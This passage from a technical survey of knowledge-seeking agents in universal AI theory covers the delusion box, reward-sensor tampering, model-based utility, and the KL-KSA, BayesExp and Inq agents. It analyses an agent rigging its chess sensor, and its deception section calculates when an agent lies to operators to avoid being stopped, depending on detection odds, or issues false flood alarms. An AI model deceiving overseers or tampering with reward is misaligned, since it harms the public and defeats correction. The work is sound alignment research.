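Statement 4 also applies only to the version of the agent that already knows the true environment. Ring and Orseau say only that they expect the learning agent to behave similarly. Orseau's optimality proof from the same year supports this expectation for deterministic worlds and suitable horizons, but it doesn't limit how long the learning agent may take to catch up with the informed one. An agent that is still learning might experiment with the box for a long time before it loses interest.

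Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the argument holds only if the box can't produce randomness. Suppose the box can toss eight fair coins at every step and show the results. There are 256 equally likely outcomes, so the 2011 agent expects each step to leave only 1/256 of the remaining weight. A real experiment with two equally likely answers would leave half, so the agent prefers the coins. It will always prefer them, because it never learns to predict them. Orseau admitted that a detuned television would trap the agent just as well. According to Orseau and colleagues, the 2013 agent doesn't count noise as information, so it has no reason to choose the coins.

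Even without randomness, a box could fool an agent with limited computing power. Orseau's defense is that the agent already knows what it would introduce. This is true of the ideal agent, which can work out in advance what any program it writes for the box will display, but a real machine can write a short program whose output it cannot foresee, such as one that prints the digits of a number that takes hours to calculate. If the machine measures learning by surprise, each digit will raise its score, although it learns nothing from them about the world outside the box. A pseudorandom number generator, software that imitates dice rolls, would have the same effect.

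The defense also requires the agent to remember what it planted, because an agent that forgets writing a message can be surprised by it. Orseau told Muehlhauser that an agent will generally find it hard to notice when the environment has changed its memory, and that robots might suffer amnesia after a collision, as people do. Whether an agent would ever want to alter its own memory or beliefs is a separate problem.

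Finally, the agent has to account for its own tampering when it interprets what it sees. Everitt and Hutter describe a chess-playing agent that doesn't. It uses its reward to learn what its designers want. It assigns probability 2/3 to their valuing a lost game at −1 and probability 1/3 to their valuing it at +1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The expected value of losing is −1/3, so the agent should prefer the neutral position. But it can also lose on purpose and rig its sensor to show a reward of 1. It then treats that reading as genuine evidence, concludes that its designers wanted it to lose, and gives the plan a value of 1.

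This agent predicts its sensor's readings with one set of beliefs, which takes the tampering into account, and interprets them with another that doesn't. It can therefore foresee that its belief in the second possibility will jump from 1/3 to 1, which can't happen to an agent that applies Bayes' rule to a single set of beliefs. Everitt and Hutter remove the incentive to tamper by allowing only actions for which the two sets agree about the possible readings. The ideal knowledge-seeker has only one set of beliefs, so it expects to learn nothing from a reading it has fixed. A practical machine that predicts with one component and measures its learning with another could have the same fault as the chess player.

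### Hibbard's alternative: a score computed on a model of the world

Hibbard agreed that a knowledge-seeker wouldn't consistently use the box, but objected that its goal is too specialized. Designers usually want a machine to do something other than learn. He therefore looked for a way to keep agents with ordinary goals away from the box.

Hibbard called his proposal model-based utility. The agent first infers a model of its environment from everything it has done and observed, and then computes its score from the state of the world according to that model. Hibbard arrived at this by considering his own motives. He cared about his dogs' happiness even when they were out of sight, and he judged it from his belief that they were resting in the kitchen. Watching a film of happy dogs would not have changed that judgment, because he would have known it was a film.

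In the simpler of Hibbard's two small examples, the world contains an on/off switch that keeps its setting for four steps and is then reset at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it predicts the next setting correctly. It normally sees the switch, but it can overwrite what it sees with anything. If it leaves its observations alone, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, averaging 0.875. If it overwrites them permanently, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. Its score depends on the switch in its model, and a fake picture of the switch doesn't help it predict the real one, so it chooses not to overwrite its observations.

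Everitt and Hutter later stated the general idea as a short theorem. They split the state of the world into the agent's tampering and everything else. If the score depends only on everything else, the tampering drops out of the formula for expected score, and the agent has no incentive to tamper for its own sake. For example, a chess player that scores 1 for a winning position on the board gains nothing from a sensor that falsely reports a win. They also described how the idea fails if a designer defines the score as "whatever the reward sensor reads". This is also a fact about the state of the world, but an agent with that score will rig the sensor.

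So model-based utility shifts the difficulty to defining the score. The designer has to describe something that the agent must later find in a model it hasn't yet learned. In Hibbard's example, the score is 1 when a person named John Smith is healthy. The agent has to recognize John Smith and health in its model, and it may fail if nothing there matches the description. A knowledge-seeker needs no such description, because its objective refers to its hypotheses in general, not to anything specific in them. For the same reason, a designer can't use that objective to make it look after John Smith.

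Hibbard gave two examples but no general proof. He also noted that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so a model-based score gives it no reason to prefer real observations to fake ones. The same limit applies to a knowledge-seeker that has learned everything, since neither kind of observation would teach it anything.

The two approaches can also be combined. In his 2014 book, Hibbard suggested using the knowledge-seeker's objective during training. The agent would seek knowledge until its model was good enough, then switch to maximizing a score that its designers had defined on the model.

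### Deceiving other people

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, a machine with broad abilities like a person's. They also argued that a knowledge-seeker would still pursue more than survival if the environment could alter its program. They judged agents throughout by whether each "behaves in accordance with its design", a standard an agent can meet while lying to everyone around it.

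The objective measures how much weight the agent's own history has ruled out. It contains no term for what anyone else believes, so the agent neither gains nor loses when a person comes to believe something true or false. The agent leaves the delusion box alone because it knows what it will see when it writes its own observation, and so would learn nothing from it. That reason doesn't stop it from deceiving people, because it may not know what a person will do after being told something false, and it can learn by watching.

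A knowledge-seeking agent that issues flood warnings to a town would choose between true and false warnings by how much it expects to learn from each. Suppose it has sent many accurate warnings and can predict how people respond to them, so it would learn nothing from sending another. It has never sent a false alarm, and it thinks people are equally likely to heed or ignore the next warning after one. It would therefore gain 1 bit of information by sending a false alarm and then another warning. If it has no better experiment available, it sends the false alarm. If it were less certain how people would respond to accurate warnings than to false ones, it would send an accurate one.

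Deception can also protect experiments that have nothing to do with people's reactions. Suppose an experiment still has 10 bits to give, and the agent's operators might stop it if they knew what it involved. The agent thinks an honest report has a 50 percent chance of ending the experiment, so it expects 5 bits from honesty. If a false report has only a 10 percent chance of discovery, and discovery would also end the experiment, the agent expects 9 bits from lying, so it lies. If the chance of discovery were 60 percent, it would expect only 4 bits from lying and would tell the truth. Good monitoring can make such an agent honest about a particular matter, but it does so by changing which option yields more information.

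Hibbard similarly concluded that knowledge-seekers in general remain open to "unintended instrumental actions", meaning things an agent does because they help with its objective, whatever that objective is. His list includes learning other people's secrets while keeping one's own, misleading people without getting caught, and confusing them with complexity. Learning secrets is especially attractive to an agent that seeks only information, because it doesn't yet know them.

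Such an agent has reasons to be honest some of the time. People who trust it may answer its questions, build instruments for it and show it their results, and people with accurate beliefs may design better experiments for it to learn from. Hibbard acknowledged that cooperation is sometimes an agent's best plan. But publishing a result it already has teaches the agent nothing, so it would share a discovery, even the cure for a disease, only if it expected to learn something in return.

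Hibbard proposed putting human values into the score, so that histories in which the agent spies, lies or manipulates score lower. A designer could add such a term to information gain, but the agent would then have to weigh honesty against knowledge, and learning would no longer be its only goal.

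## Telling information from noise, 2013 to 2017

Orseau's 2011 agent works only in worlds without chance. It would watch Hibbard's box of eight coins forever. In 2013 Orseau and colleagues published a successor that doesn't count noise as information. They named it KL-KSA, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Leike and Hutter call it the information-seeking agent in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

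### Why chance attracts the entropy-seeking agent

The agent from the earlier example considers hypotheses A and B equally likely and can run a test worth 0.531 bits. Suppose it can also watch a random source that shows one of four symbols, each with probability ¼ whether A or B is true. The next symbol has an entropy of 2 bits, while the test has two equally likely results and so an entropy of 1 bit. An entropy-seeking agent therefore watches the source. Its beliefs about A and B don't change, so it makes the same choice at every step and never runs the test. An information-seeking agent runs the test, because the symbols provide no information about A and B.

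The other version of the 2011 agent, which tries to leave as little prior weight as possible, fails in the same way. When hypotheses are probabilistic, the remaining weight is the probability the mixture gave to the whole history. A symbol from the source multiplies that probability by ¼ and a first result from the test multiplies it by ½, so the agent again prefers the source.

Planning further ahead doesn't help. Ten symbols from the source have an entropy of 20 bits, while ten test results have less than 5.7 bits. At most 1 bit comes from uncertainty about which hypothesis is true, and each run adds 0.469 bits from chance.

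The problem with entropy is that it includes the randomness within each hypothesis, which no evidence can reduce. Expected information gain excludes this randomness, as the table shows in bits.

| Option | Entropy of the result | Part due to chance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test for A or B | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| A flawless test for A or B | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| The random source | 2.000 | 2.000 | 0 |
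| A source that may be random or may follow a pattern | 1.549 | 1.000 | 0.549 |

The information-seeking agent will run a partly random test if it can learn from the result. Almost half of this test's entropy is due to chance, but the agent still runs it because A and B give heads different probabilities.

The agent also has to learn that a source is noise before it can ignore it. Suppose it considers a source equally likely to be random or to follow a known pattern that fixes the next symbol. The agent expects to gain 0.549 bits from the first symbol, slightly more than from the test, so an agent that looks one step ahead watches the source first. If the symbol breaks the pattern, the agent knows that the source is random and has no reason to look again. If the symbol fits, the agent becomes 80 percent sure of the pattern. It expects only 0.448 bits from another symbol, so it runs the test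 next. With more possible patterns, it might watch for longer.

### The definition of 2013

Orseau and colleagues defined the agent for any countable set of hypotheses, meaning any set that could be written as a list, even an endless one. The hypotheses can be probabilistic, and the agent can use any prior over them. The researchers were most interested in the set of all computable environments, including those that involve chance, under a prior based on Solomonoff's, which favors simple hypotheses.

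Leike and Hutter write the definition with a last step m, after which the agent counts nothing. Let h be the history, π (pi) a policy, and x a possible sequence of observations from now until step m. In the notation used so far, the value of the policy is

V(π, h) = Σ over ν of w(ν | h) · Σ over x of ν(x | h, π) · log₂ [ ν(x | h, π) / ξ(x | h, π) ]

Here w(ν | h) is the agent's current belief in hypothesis ν. The terms ν(x | h, π) and ξ(x | h, π) are the probabilities of the sequence x under ν and under the mixture, respectively, if the agent follows π. The value is the same belief-weighted average of divergences as before, taken over whole futures instead of single observations. An information-seeking agent follows a policy with the highest value.

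For example, suppose the policy is to run the test for A and B twice. Hypothesis A gives two heads a probability of 0.81, two tails 0.01, and each mixed pair 0.09. Hypothesis B swaps the first two figures. The mixture therefore gives 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails and 0.09 to each mixed pair. The mixed pairs add nothing to the sum, because A, B and the mixture agree about them. The other two pairs give

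0.81 · log₂(0.81 / 0.41) + 0.01 · log₂(0.01 / 0.41) = 0.742 bits

under A, and the same under B, so the policy is worth 0.742 bits. This equals the 0.531 bits expected from the first run plus the 0.211 bits expected from the second, so scoring whole futures agrees with adding up the expected gains step by step.

The entropy-seeking agent's value in the same notation is

V(π, h) = −Σ over x of ξ(x | h, π) · log₂ ξ(x | h, π)

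The two formulas are identical when every hypothesis is deterministic. A deterministic hypothesis gives probability 1 to a single future x. For that future, the logarithm in the first formula becomes log₂ [1 / ξ(x | h, π)], which is −log₂ ξ(x | h, π). The beliefs in all the hypotheses that predict x add up to ξ(x | h, π), so grouping the hypotheses by the future they predict turns the first formula into the second. Leike and Hutter report that both agents are strongly asymptotically optimal at their own goals in all deterministic computable environments.

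This equivalence depends on the agent's hypotheses as well as the world. Even in a deterministic world, an entropy-seeking agent can be drawn to a source that it wrongly believes to be random, and it will stay there until it learns the pattern.

Many practical models have adjustable numbers, called parameters, in place of a list of programs. Biehl and colleagues restate the 2013 objective for this case. Each setting of the parameters defines an environment, and the agent maximizes the information its future sensor readings will give about the right setting. They add that one could extend the objective to uncertainty about the prior itself, and that approximate Bayesian inference would help compute the objective.

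### Learning about actions the agent does not take

Orseau and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that the information-seeking agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take. AIXI has no such guarantee, because it can stop trying an action while its prediction about that action is still wrong.

The key to the theorem is a link between how much the agent expects to learn from an action and how wrong its forecast for that action can be. Let μ (mu) be the true environment. The expected information gain of an action is a sum of divergences, one for each hypothesis, weighted by belief. The true environment is one of the hypotheses, and no divergence is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the true environment's own term:

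expected information gain ≥ w(μ | h) · KL(μ ‖ ξ)

The agent can calculate the left side from its own beliefs, but not the divergence on the right, which measures its error, because it doesn't know which hypothesis is μ. However, when the left side is small and μ has a reasonable weight, the error must also be small.

Suppose the best available action offers only 0.001 bits of information and the agent gives the true environment a probability of 0.1. Then for every action, whether or not the agent takes it, the divergence of the truth from the agent's forecast is at most 0.001 / 0.1 = 0.01 bits. By a standard inequality, the agent's probability for any result is therefore within 6 percentage points of the true probability.

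The proof also has to show that the best available gain shrinks toward zero while the true environment keeps some weight. The argument that the gain shrinks is much like the one for the 2011 agent. An agent that looks one step ahead and starts with two equally likely hypotheses can expect to gain at most 1 bit in total. It therefore expects to take at most 100 actions that each offer 0.01 bits or more. The true hypothesis has half the weight in that expectation, so the average number of such actions in the true environment is at most 200. After the last one, every available action offers less than 0.01 bits, and the same argument works for any smaller threshold.

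Misleading evidence can temporarily lower the weight the agent gives the true environment, but rarely by much. The probability that this weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is at most 1 in 100, and for a thousandth, it is at most 1 in 1,000.

In the earlier case with odds of 1,024 to 1, AIXI did not test the probe and the 2011 agent did. The information-seeking agent tests it too, for an expected gain of 0.011 bits. Now suppose the safe action pays 0 or 1 on a fair coin toss, instead of always paying ½. AIXI expects the same reward and still doesn't test the probe. The entropy-seeking agent now gets 1 bit per step from the coin, so it stays with the safe action. Only the information-seeking agent still tests the probe.

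The theorem doesn't specify how long this learning takes. The inequality is very weak while the true environment has a tiny weight. At a weight of 2^(−40), for example, an expected gain of 0.001 bits allows a divergence of about a billion bits.

The guarantee also concerns what would happen from the agent's present position, so an agent that has burned a book unread may never learn what was in it. Orseau and colleagues do argue, however, that the agent avoids inescapable traps. An agent that can predict the result of every action may still not know which hypothesis is true, because several may make the same predictions about everything it could still observe.

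### Worlds that end

The entropy-seeking agent also fails when the possibility that the world will end makes its probabilities add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter gave the earlier example of this, in which the agent prefers a useless action to a useful one.

The useful action ends the world with probability 0.9. The mixture gives each of its two possible answers a probability of 0.05, so the entropy formula yields

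2 · 0.05 · log₂(1 / 0.05) = 0.432

The useless action has only one possible answer, with probability 0.5, so its score is 0.5 · log₂(1 / 0.5) = 0.5. The score is above zero because it wrongly counts the chance of the world ending as something the agent could learn.

Information gain, calculated from the same incomplete probabilities, ranks the actions correctly. The useful action scores 0.1 bits because it identifies the world one time in ten, and the useless action scores 0.

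Rescaling the mixture's probabilities, as Leike and Hutter do, corrects the entropy-seeking agent's ranking, but it also makes the agent choose as if the world could not end. The agent gives no weight to the 90% chance that its preferred action ends the world.

One could instead remove every program that eventually stops, but there is no general way to tell which programs will run forever. Leike and Hutter proved that, for at least one choice of the computer on which the programs run, no ordinary program can even produce estimates that converge to the resulting probabilities. An ordinary program can do this for the rescaled probabilities.

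### How uncomputable the agents are

Leike and Hutter call a quantity limit computable if a program can produce estimates that converge to it, even if no one knows how close the latest estimate is. They regard limit computability as the least one should ask of an ideal agent, because an ordinary computer can't approximate a quantity that isn't limit computable, however long it runs.

Both knowledge-seeking agents pass this test if the horizon is finite and a small shortfall is acceptable. For any margin ε, however small, there is a limit-computable policy whose value is always within ε of the best possible. The proof first shows that the mixture is limit computable. A computer can run all programs in parallel and add each program's weight to a total when its output matches the history. The total never falls, and it converges to the probability that the mixture assigns to that history. The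 values of policies are calculated from these probabilities by adding, multiplying, dividing and taking logarithms, so they are limit computable too.

Finding an exactly optimal policy is harder because actions can be exactly or nearly tied. Suppose two actions are worth exactly 0.3 bits each. Their estimated values keep changing slightly, so a program that always picks the action with the higher estimate may switch between them forever. If the policy only has to be within 0.01 bits of optimal, either action is acceptable and the program can stop switching. Leike and Hutter proved only that exactly optimal policies are at most one level higher than approximately optimal ones in the standard ranking of uncomputable problems. A machine at that level would need an oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. They left open whether exact policies are that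 hard, but expected that they are.

Similarly, Leike showed that AIXI is not limit computable but that policies within any fixed margin of it are. By this measure, approximating the pursuit of knowledge is no harder than approximating the pursuit of reward. This doesn't make either agent practical, because a limit-computable policy may take arbitrarily long to start making good choices.

Leike and Hutter also used the result to improve a reward-seeking agent called BayesExp, which Lattimore had designed in 2013. BayesExp compares the most information it could expect to gain with a threshold that falls toward zero over time. If the expected gain is above the threshold, it follows the information-seeking policy for a while. Otherwise it takes one step in pursuit of reward.

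Each exploration phase lasts long enough to cover nearly all the weight that the agent gives to later rewards, so its length depends on how the agent discounts the future. If each step counts for 99 percent as much as the one before, and the threshold for the remaining weight is 0.01, a phase lasts 459 steps. Exploration phases become rarer as the agent has less left to learn.

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided that the phases don't lengthen too quickly over time. The usual geometric discounting meets this condition, but some slower kinds don't. Leike and Hutter expected BayesExp not to be limit computable. They replaced its two exact policies with near-optimal ones, which gave a limit-computable agent with the same guarantee. In this design, the information-seeking agent is a component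 that explores for the sake of reward, and only when there is something worth finding out.

### Experiments in small worlds

Orseau and colleagues ran several toy experiments in 2013, and the agent behaved as their theory predicted. Aslanides (2016) made a broader comparison in *AIXIJS*, which presents software that runs AIXI and several alternative agents in a web browser. As far as Aslanides knew, these experiments were the first to compare such agents in non-trivial settings.

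AIXIjs includes three knowledge-seekers. In their 2017 survey, Aslanides and colleagues call them Square-KSA, Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA, after the formulas for the agents' expected scores. The first two are the two versions of the 2011 agent, and KL-KSA is the information-seeking agent.

Most of the experiments take place in a maze on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles. The agent starts in the top left corner. At each step it can move in one of four directions or stay still, and it senses which of the four neighboring tiles are walls. One tile holds a dispenser that gives a reward with probability 0.75 whenever the agent is there, though a knowledge-seeking agent treats the reward as just another observation.

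Aslanides gave the agents two sets of hypotheses. In the simpler set, the agent knows the maze and is unsure only where the dispenser is. There are at most 100 hypotheses, one for each tile, so the agent can learn at most 6.6 bits. In the other set, the agent has to learn what every tile contains. If each tile can be a wall, a dispenser or empty, there are about 5 × 10^47 possible mazes. No program could list them all, but the agent's program only has to keep separate beliefs about 100 tiles.

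The agents can't check every possible future either. One of the demonstrations uses a horizon of six steps, and with five actions that gives 15,625 action sequences, before counting the different observations that might follow. AIXIjs therefore plans by Monte Carlo tree search. It simulates a limited number of futures, drawing each observation at random from the agent's mixture. It mostly simulates the actions that have scored best so far but sometimes tries the others.

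Results in AIXIjs depend heavily on how many simulations the planner runs. Aslanides tested a reward-seeker that knew the true environment from the start, and with very few simulations it never found the dispenser. A poor result can therefore come from the planner instead of the agent's goal.

The "Hooked on noise" experiment added a tile near a corner. The tile produced random observations and no reward. Both entropy-seeking agents became stuck on the noise and failed to explore, while the information-seeking agent explored the maze normally.

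This is unsurprising given the quantities involved. Each observation has four bits, one for each neighboring tile. If the noisy tile produced all 16 combinations equally often, each step there would have 4 bits of entropy. Two such steps would total 8 bits, more than the agent could ever learn about a dispenser hidden on one of 100 tiles. A first visit to a tile with a 1 in 100 chance of holding the dispenser yields only about 0.056 bits on average.

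This confirms the theory in a setting that suits it well, because the designer supplied the hypotheses and the information-seeking agent only had to measure how much they disagreed. Separating noise from ignorance is harder for a neural network, which has no list of hypotheses to compare.

The information-seeking agent also did much better than the other two in the ordinary maze when it had to learn about every tile. A likely reason is that the dispenser is also a source of noise. Even when an agent knows that a tile holds the dispenser, the reward there still has an entropy of 0.81 bits at every step. This attracts an entropy-seeking agent, but an information-seeking agent has nothing more to learn from it.

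In one run, the information-seeking agent was deep in the maze by step 14 and first reached the dispenser at step 72. It had visited every tile it could reach well before step 200, but was still exploring at that point. It could still learn a little by going back, because a dispenser gives nothing a quarter of the time, so getting nothing on one visit doesn't prove that a tile is empty.

How much an agent explored depended on its hypotheses as well as its goal. With the larger set of hypotheses, AIXI also kept exploring after it had found the only dispenser, because its prior gave every tile a high probability of holding a dispenser and treated the tiles as independent. Finding one dispenser therefore didn't make AIXI expect fewer elsewhere. In the simpler set, every hypothesis included only one dispenser.

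With the simpler set of hypotheses, both entropy-seeking agents collected significantly more reward than the reward-seeking agent, a result Aslanides couldn't explain. Their attraction to the dispenser's randomness may account for their high scores, since an agent that stays to watch the dispenser also receives its rewards. But it doesn't explain why the reward-seeking agent did worse.

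## When there is little left to learn, 2013 to 2019

An agent in AIXIjs that was unsure only about where the dispenser stood could learn at most 6.6 bits, however long it explored. Many much larger sets of hypotheses also limit how much an agent can learn. Two reward-seeking agents, BayesExp and Inq, rely on this limit. As the information runs out, they explore less and spend more time collecting reward, whereas a pure knowledge-seeking agent has no other goal to pursue.

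### The limit on total information gain

Each step's information gain is a drop in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. The entropy after one step is also the entropy before the next, so when the gains are added up, everything cancels except the first and last terms:

total expected gain = H(prior) − expected H(beliefs at the end) ≤ H(prior)

The inequality holds because entropy is never negative. A policy's total expected information gain is therefore at most the entropy of the prior, however many steps it takes.

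Looking at one hypothesis at a time gives the same limit. If ν is true, its weight can rise from w(ν) to at most 1, so the logarithm can rise by at most −log₂ w(ν) bits. The prior-weighted average of these amounts is the prior's entropy. In the earlier example, the four deterministic worlds had weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so identifying them takes 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits respectively, and the weighted average is 1.75 bits.

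Chance doesn't raise this limit, but an entropy-seeking agent in a noisy world has no limit at all.

The limit is an average under the agent's own mixture, and the agent may have thought the true world unlikely. If the true world has prior weight w(μ), the gains the agent expects along the way can add up to as much as H(prior) / w(μ) on average. In the example, this limit is 14 bits if D is the true world. If the true world's weight is 2^(−40), the limit is still finite but too large to be useful.

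### Priors with infinite entropy

The limit is meaningful only if the prior has finite entropy. Leike's point that such a prior makes discounting unnecessary comes from a theorem in Lattimore's 2013 thesis, *Theory of general reinforcement learning*.

A prior's weights can add up to 1 and its entropy can still be infinite. For example, the hypotheses could come in groups, where group k has a total weight of 2^(−k) shared equally among 2^(2^k) hypotheses.

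| Group | Total weight | Number of hypotheses | Bits needed to identify one | Contribution to the entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 256 | 11 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 20 | 1.25 |

Every group contributes more than 1 bit and there are infinitely many groups, so the entropy is infinite. Whichever hypothesis is true, the agent needs only a finite number of bits to identify it, but the expected number is infinite. *Infinite Shannon entropy* (2012) gives other examples, including one in which the nth probability is proportional to 1 / (n · (ln n)²).

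The standard simplicity prior, with weights 2^(−K), has the same problem. Tadaki (2008) showed in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that any prior of this type over strings of bits has infinite entropy, because it gives long strings too much weight. A program can specify the number n in about log₂ n + 2 · log₂ log₂ n bits, so all the strings of length n together have a weight of at least a constant times 1 / (n · (log₂ n)²). Most of these strings take about n bits to describe, so together they contribute at least a constant times 1 / (log₂ n)² to the entropy, and the sum of these contributions over all n is infinite.

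The result carries over from strings to environments. For every string, there is a computable world that displays it, marks its end and then stays blank. The program for this world is only a fixed number of bits longer than the program for the string. The entropy is still infinite when the programs' running time is limited, as *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves for a version of the prior that a computer can calculate.

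An agent with this prior can still plan up to a fixed last step, because each observation can provide only a limited amount of information. With 16 possible observations, for example, the limit is 4 bits. But with an endless horizon and no discounting, a plan to start learning now and a plan to waste a thousand steps first can both have infinite value, so the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

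A slightly steeper prior removes the problem. Inq's designers used weights proportional to 2^(−K(1 + ε)) for some small positive ε. The entropy then depends on the sum of K · 2^(−K(1 + ε)) over all hypotheses. Each term is 2^(−K) times K · 2^(−εK). The second factor never exceeds 0.53 / ε, and the weights 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the sum is finite, and at most 5.3 when ε is 0.1. With that ε, the change divides the weight of a 100-bit program by a further 2^10, or 1,024, before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. How much the agent can expect to learn therefore depends partly on how strongly its designer favored simple worlds.

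### BayesExp and its falling threshold

BayesExp explores only when it could expect to gain more information than its falling threshold, and the entropy limit explains why exploration takes up a shrinking share of its time. Suppose the prior has an entropy of 10 bits and the threshold has fallen to 0.01 bits. Every exploration phase so far had an expected gain of more than 0.01 bits, and these gains can total at most 10 bits, so under the agent's prior there have been at most 1,000 phases on average. If none lasted longer than 459 steps, exploration has taken at most 459,000 steps on average. If the threshold took 100 million steps to fall this far, that is less than half a percent of the agent's steps.

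The proof requires the threshold to fall slowly enough that the length of a phase divided by the threshold grows more slowly than time. Otherwise, exploration could take up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The threshold also has to keep falling. With a fixed threshold, the agent would eventually stop exploring for good, which is how AIXI fails. Leike gives the example of a path to a better reward that may open at any step, or never. The agent can find out whether the path is open only by walking the length of its horizon, and a path that was closed at the last visit may have opened since, so the agent has to keep checking forever. The total information gained can still be finite, because each check can yield less than the one before. For example, gains of ½, ¼, ⅛ bit and so on never stop, but they add up to 1 bit.

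Leike finds that exploring first and then switching permanently to seeking reward would work if the agent switched at the right time. However, the right time depends on the true environment, which the agent doesn't know.

The published version of BayesExp, in Lattimore and Hutter's *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (2014), measures disagreement between predictions instead of information gain. The agent has a finite set of hypotheses and a fixed threshold. It considers only its current policy and policies that would be best for reward in some world it still finds plausible. It explores if, under one of these policies, a plausible hypothesis's predictions differ from the mixture's by more than the threshold. Each time it explores, it adds the square of each hypothesis's disagreement with the mixture to that hypothesis's running total, and it drops hypotheses whose total gets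 too high. With 100 hypotheses, a threshold of 0.1 and a 5 percent allowance for wrongly dropping the true one, the agent can explore at most about 106,000 times. It ignores facts that make no difference to any policy it considers, whereas an agent using the information-gain version investigates them too.

A limited supply of information can also limit how much reward an agent loses while learning. *Entropic Regret I* studies agents that pick a hypothesis at random according to their beliefs and act as if it were true. It proves that whenever such an agent expects to lose reward by doing so, it also expects to learn at least a certain amount. An agent with a finite amount to learn can therefore expect only finite losses, with a bound that depends on the entropy of its prior.

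### Inq

BayesExp meets only the weak standard of optimality because it commits to each exploration phase in advance. The phases become rare, so the agent's average shortfall goes to zero, but the shortfall still jumps up whenever a phase starts, because the agent is about to neglect reward for its full horizon.

Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that avoids these jumps. Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, appears in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019). At each step it considers "expeditions", which are plans for gaining as much information as possible in a given number of steps. It considers expeditions of every length m, including those it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. It takes the next action of any particular expedition with probability

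ρ = min { 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain of the expedition }

where the designer sets η. If Inq doesn't choose any expedition, it takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward.

The first term in the formula caps the probabilities so that they add up to at most 1. A one-step expedition has a probability of at most 1/2. Two two-step expeditions are possible at any time, one starting now and one that could have started a step ago, and each has a probability of at most 1/12. The second term makes Inq less likely to explore as it runs out of things to learn. If η is 1, an expedition worth 0.001 bits has a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

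Inq decides again at every step instead of committing to finish an expedition, so long expeditions are extremely rare. Inq chooses a given six-step expedition with a probability of at most 1/252 at each step, so its chance of completing one by choosing it six times in a row is at most about 1 in 256 trillion. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent locked into long expeditions would keep having periods when it did badly.

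Their theorem says that Inq's shortfall goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. The proof has four steps:

1. Inq completes an m-step expedition with probability ρ^m, and the expedition has an expected gain of at least ρ / η. So each opportunity adds at least ρ^(m+1) / η to the total expected gain. The prior's entropy limits this total, so ρ must go to zero.
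2. Since ρ falls below its cap only when the expected gain is small, the most informative expedition of each length must eventually offer almost nothing. Every other plan of that length offers even less.
3. With probability 1, the agent's belief in the true environment never sinks toward zero. As in the 2013 theorem, its predictions about every plan must then be close to the truth.
4. The plan that Inq expects to bring the most reward is therefore close to the best one available, and Inq almost always follows it, because its total probability of exploring has gone to zero.

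Inq escapes Lattimore and Hutter's 2011 impossibility proof because it chooses partly at random, which lets it explore ever more rarely without ever stopping.

The theorem requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent doesn't become more and more farsighted. Otherwise, the stretch of future that matters to the agent could grow faster than its ability to predict that future. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an unbounded horizon can meet the strong standard in all computable environments. They also point out that no computable policy can meet the standard in all of these environments, though Inq is computable for many smaller sets of hypotheses, such as finite ones.

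An agent can meet the standard and still do badly. One that destroys itself at the first step and receives no reward afterwards meets it, because nothing it could do from then on would be any better. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) also describes Mentee, an agent that gives up the guarantee of meeting the standard and leaves exploration to a human mentor.

Agents that keep returning to the same situations can learn by occasionally trying a random action, so they don't need anything as elaborate as Inq. Cohen and colleagues were thinking of agents that don't return to the same situations, such as a chatbot that never has exactly the same conversation twice. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists information-based exploration among the few known methods that work in environments this general.

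Cohen and colleagues ran their experiments in much simpler worlds, AIXIjs mazes with one dispenser, and averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared Inq with BayesExp and with Thompson sampling, a method that draws one hypothesis at random from the agent's beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. All three did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq and BayesExp were again about equal, but Inq did better than Thompson sampling, probably because the planner looked only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling drew a hypothesis that put the dispenser more than six steps away, the planner found no reward within reach and the agent moved at random. Inq and BayesExp could still learn something from the nearest unvisited tile.

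Catt's thesis describes Inq as outperforming other known asymptotically optimal agents, but in these mazes it beat only Thompson sampling, and only on the larger grid. The experiments support using information gain to guide exploration. They don't test Inq's theoretical advantage over BayesExp, which concerns behavior in the limit and in far more varied worlds.

### An agent with nothing else to do

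An information-seeking agent has the same limited supply of information as BayesExp and Inq, but it doesn't explore less as the supply runs low. It takes the option with the highest expected information gain. Dividing every expected gain by a million leaves the ranking unchanged, so the agent pursues a millionth of a bit as consistently as it once pursued a whole bit.

In the earlier test for A and B, the agent is almost certain of A after 18 heads and 2 tails, and another run would be worth about a quadrillionth of a bit. If every other option is worth less, the agent runs the test again, even if each run uses up a town's drinking water.

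No work cited here studies an agent at this late stage, but a made-up example shows what the definition implies. Suppose an agent has 10 bits left to learn. It can gain six of them safely, at one bit per step. To gain the other four, it must take a risky action that ends all learning with probability p and otherwise reveals all four at once. There is no discounting, and the agent has plenty of time. The table gives the expected total in bits for three plans.

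| p | Risky action first | Safe bits only | Safe bits first, then the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.90 | 6 | 9.96 |
| 0.5 | 5.00 | 6 | 8.00 |
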